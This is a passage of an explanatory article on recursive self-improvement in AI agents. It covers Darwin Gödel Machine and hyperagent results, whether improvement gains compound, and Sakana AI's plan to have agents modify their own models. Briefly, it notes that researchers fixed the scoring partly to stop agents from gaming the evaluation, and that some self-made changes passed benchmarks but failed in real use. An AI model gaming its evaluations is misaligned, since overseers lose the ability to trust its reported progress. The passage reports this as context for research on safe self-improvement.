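| No archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions rewritten by people for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from fixing that. A human-designed reviewer program scored 0.630. Hyperagents did not do significantly better than the version whose instructions people had rewritten, but they did not need that manual work. On coding they did about as well as the original system, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

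The meta agents also invented ways to keep track of their work. One kept notes on earlier generations, recording that generation 55 had judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, while generation 64 was better balanced. It then planned to combine their strengths. Another change recorded scores over time and calculated whether they were still rising.

The agents cannot change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds. They also cannot change how parents are chosen, except in a preliminary experiment. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts partly for safety and partly to stop agents from gaming the evaluation. They suggest that later systems could also generate new tasks as the agents improve, which would add the third pillar of Clune's AI-GA proposal.

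### Do the gains compound?

Gains compound if one improvement makes later ones easier to find, but this can happen without progress accelerating. Suppose the first round of changes adds 10 points to an agent's ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total approaches 20 points. If the agent gets better at improving itself, so that each round adds 80% as much as the last, the total approaches 50. Progress still slows down in this case, and it would accelerate only if each round added more than the last.

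The best evidence for compounding comes from an experiment with hyperagents. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, and used them to improve an agent that grades solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The meta agents could not change during this test. After 50 rounds, the best graders produced by the original meta agent had a median score of 0, while those produced by the evolved meta agents scored 0.62. Transferring only the evolved task agents gave 0.10. The evolved meta agents had therefore learned something general about how to improve an agent, although here too the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format.

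The advantage mostly disappeared when the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience gave hyperagents a head start, but there is no sign that it made them improve faster. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

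*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. But it finds no established case of "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". It identifies the main constraints as the quality of feedback, interactions between changes and the lack of independent testing.

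Benchmarks are also a poor way to detect acceleration. A score cannot rise above 100%, and small test sets make it hard to tell whether one round produced a larger gain than another. A convincing experiment would need a fixed budget per round, new tasks that remain difficult, and enough repeated runs to measure how the gains change from round to round.

Gains probably also shrink because the language model is fixed. Once an agent has good tools and a sensible way of working, most of its remaining errors are the model's own. Ren and colleagues distinguish between changing the program around a model, which is quick to do and easy to reverse, and changing the model itself, which is slower but can improve its performance across many tasks. The clearest sign of acceleration in 2026 is METR's estimate that Anthropic, where people and AI systems train new models together, is improving its models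 about twice as fast as before.

### Sakana AI's plan to go further

Several groups now want self-improving systems to change their underlying model as well as their code. Zhang and colleagues left this out of the Darwin Gödel Machine because training a model takes a lot of computation, but they name it as a future direction. Researchers at Meta contributed to the work on hyperagents, and Schmidhuber co-authored the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper.

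Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, announced a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo in 2026. Its plan begins with models designed for agents. These would power an automated scientist, which would help build better models. Later, agents would write, test and verify the code of their own underlying models. The company describes this as a path to exponentially improving AI, but the earlier projects it lists show useful automated research, not exponential improvement. It also acknowledges that its systems have produced changes that passed benchmarks but failed in real use.

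Sakana AI hopes to make evolutionary search work with modest computing power by getting more from each trial. Its main example is ShinkaEvolve, which solved some optimization problems with only 150 samples. Candidates for a new model would take far more computation to test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. If each candidate needed a $100,000 training run, 80 candidates would cost $8 million. Small training runs would be cheaper, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, as the search for the Lion optimizer showed.
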